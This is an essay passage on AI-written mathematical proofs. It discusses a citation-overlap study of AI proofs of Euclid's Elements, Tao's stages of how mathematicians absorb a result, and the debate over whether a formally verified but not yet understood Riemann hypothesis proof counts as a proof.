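*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* measured this kind of unfamiliarity. The researchers had three AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook from about 300 BC, and compared the results with the proofs in a standard English translation. For each proposition, they took all the definitions and earlier results cited in either proof and calculated the share that appeared in both. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, they have two out of four in common, which scores 0.5. When one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, went through the book three times, its proofs scored about 0.68 against one another but only 0.37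 against Euclid's.

The AI proofs differed from Euclid's mainly in relying more on definitions and basic assumptions and less on earlier theorems. Definitions and basic assumptions make up about 40 per cent of Opus's citations, compared with 13 per cent of Euclid's. One proposition says that if two ratios are equal, they stay equal when the second number in each is added to the first. For example, 2:3 equals 4:6, so 5:3 equals 10:6. Euclid derives this from three earlier theorems, while the AI used the definition of equal ratios and cited none of those theorems. Telling a model to prefer established theorems made almost no difference. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words for Opus and 702 for the newer Fable 5.1, compared with 314 for Euclid.

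Where an AI's proof differed from Euclid's, about half of its extra citations were to results that Euclid's proof relied on indirectly. In those places, the AI spelled out an argument that Euclid had covered by citing a theorem. This kind of strangeness should be fairly easy to remove, because an editor can replace the extra steps with a reference to the theorem.

Real differences were more common in harder propositions. Opus took another route in about 10 per cent of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69 per cent of those with the longest. Newer models showed no common trend. Fable 5.1 departed from Euclid's route in only 34 propositions, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 161. The researchers studied citations, not readers, so they could only suggest that this style makes proofs harder to understand.

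### From a proof to a textbook

Tao's account of how a community takes in a new result helps to explain why confirming the Riemann proof took a day and understanding it is taking much longer. In his essay on mathematics and AI, Tao describes five stages:

1. Someone generates a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
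5. It enters the textbooks in its most natural form, connected to related results.

AI has sped up the first two stages enormously. Tao expects it to improve at the third, but he says good explanation is a much vaguer target than correctness. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. When people write up an argument, they leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. AI systems often write at length about trivial steps and hurry through the new ones. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought out more of them.

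The fourth stage takes time because other people have to digest the result for themselves, even if the author writes well and describes the false starts. At the fifth stage, many people have to agree on which form of the result is worth teaching, and they can only judge that once they have used it. Tao thinks the fifth stage is the most valuable, partly because AI systems learned their mathematics from what it produced.

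In August he warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and three months later they had one.

Events since then mostly support him, although the third stage has gone faster than he might have expected. Within two weeks of the announcement, people had produced a much shorter proof, a partial guide, a short conditional derivation and a paper that sets out the whole argument in words. If Liu's paper or a successor holds up, AI may have sped up the third stage nearly as much as the first two. Reading time could then be what holds mathematicians back, because they can now produce explanations faster than anyone can study them.

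Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true and having a full account of why. Although the theorem's truth is already settled, he thinks mathematicians still need to close this gap because methods "only travel through minds". Unless someone understands why a long chain of theta lifts works, nobody can apply the idea to another problem. He adds that even an excellent AI explanation would not clear the debt until people could use the ideas, and that universities reward people far more for new theorems than for guides to someone else's proof.

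This is a good reason for people to want to understand the proof, but they may no longer be the only ones who can apply its method to other problems. Claude helped find the argument and helped Sernau shorten it, so it could probably help apply the method elsewhere before anyone fully understood it. Mathematicians would then have more results, but their understanding would fall further behind.

### Whether an unintelligible proof is a proof

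Some people deny that the Lean files amount to a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians normally rely on one another's word for much of what they believe. But a proof gives them a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's word, since each of them can in principle go through it alone. Past proofs could do this because they contained ideas that one expert could understand and pass on to another.

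Textbook proofs have gaps and small mistakes. People usually explain why we can trust them anyway by saying that someone could turn them into formal proofs, with every step spelled out. Many mathematicians therefore regard formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede argue that the large number of AI-written formal proofs should make people reconsider this ideal. A computer can check such a proof without anyone gaining the insight that proofs used to provide, so they propose reserving the word "proof" for arguments that people can understand and share.

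Tao nearly agrees. He wrote in the same essay that a proof "no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete", even after formal verification. His rule of thumb is that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also objects that nobody can take responsibility for a document that nobody understands, and that mathematicians then end up depending on machines that a few companies control.

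Those who count the Lean files as a proof can appeal to David Hilbert's definition from about a hundred years ago. Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The definition does not mention readers, so by Hilbert's standard Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, whether or not anyone ever understands it.

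Fukui's essay also contains an answer to the worry about taking someone's word. People who doubt the certification can run a checker on their own computers. They then have to trust the checker and the people who wrote the formal statement, but not Alpöge, Anthropic or a referee. The association maintains that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct, but that is true of any long proof, and few journal articles have had so many independent checks.

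Mathematicians already accept a proof that nobody has read from beginning to end. The classification of the finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that experts understand each part and can explain it to others. This seems right, and a reasonable version of their requirement would be that the community as a whole understands a proof, even if no individual does. The Riemann proof does not meet that requirement yet, but it might within months.

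De Toffoli and Duede's proposed definition has an awkward consequence, however. If readers finish Liu's paper next spring and find it sound, the definition would imply that the Riemann hypothesis had no proof until then, although everyone already had excellent grounds for believing it. It seems clearer to say that mathematicians have a proof but lack an explanation.

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson offer a way to keep what is right in the objection without changing the meaning of the word. They argue that a proof can be valuable to knowledge even if nobody could turn it into a correct formal one, and that formal correctness is not enough to make a proof valuable. The August result fits this view well, because once people had condensed Claude's argument, others could find a second proof and improve the bound.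 The 17 million lines released in November established a far more important theorem, but most of what mathematicians have learned from them so far has come from the shorter versions.
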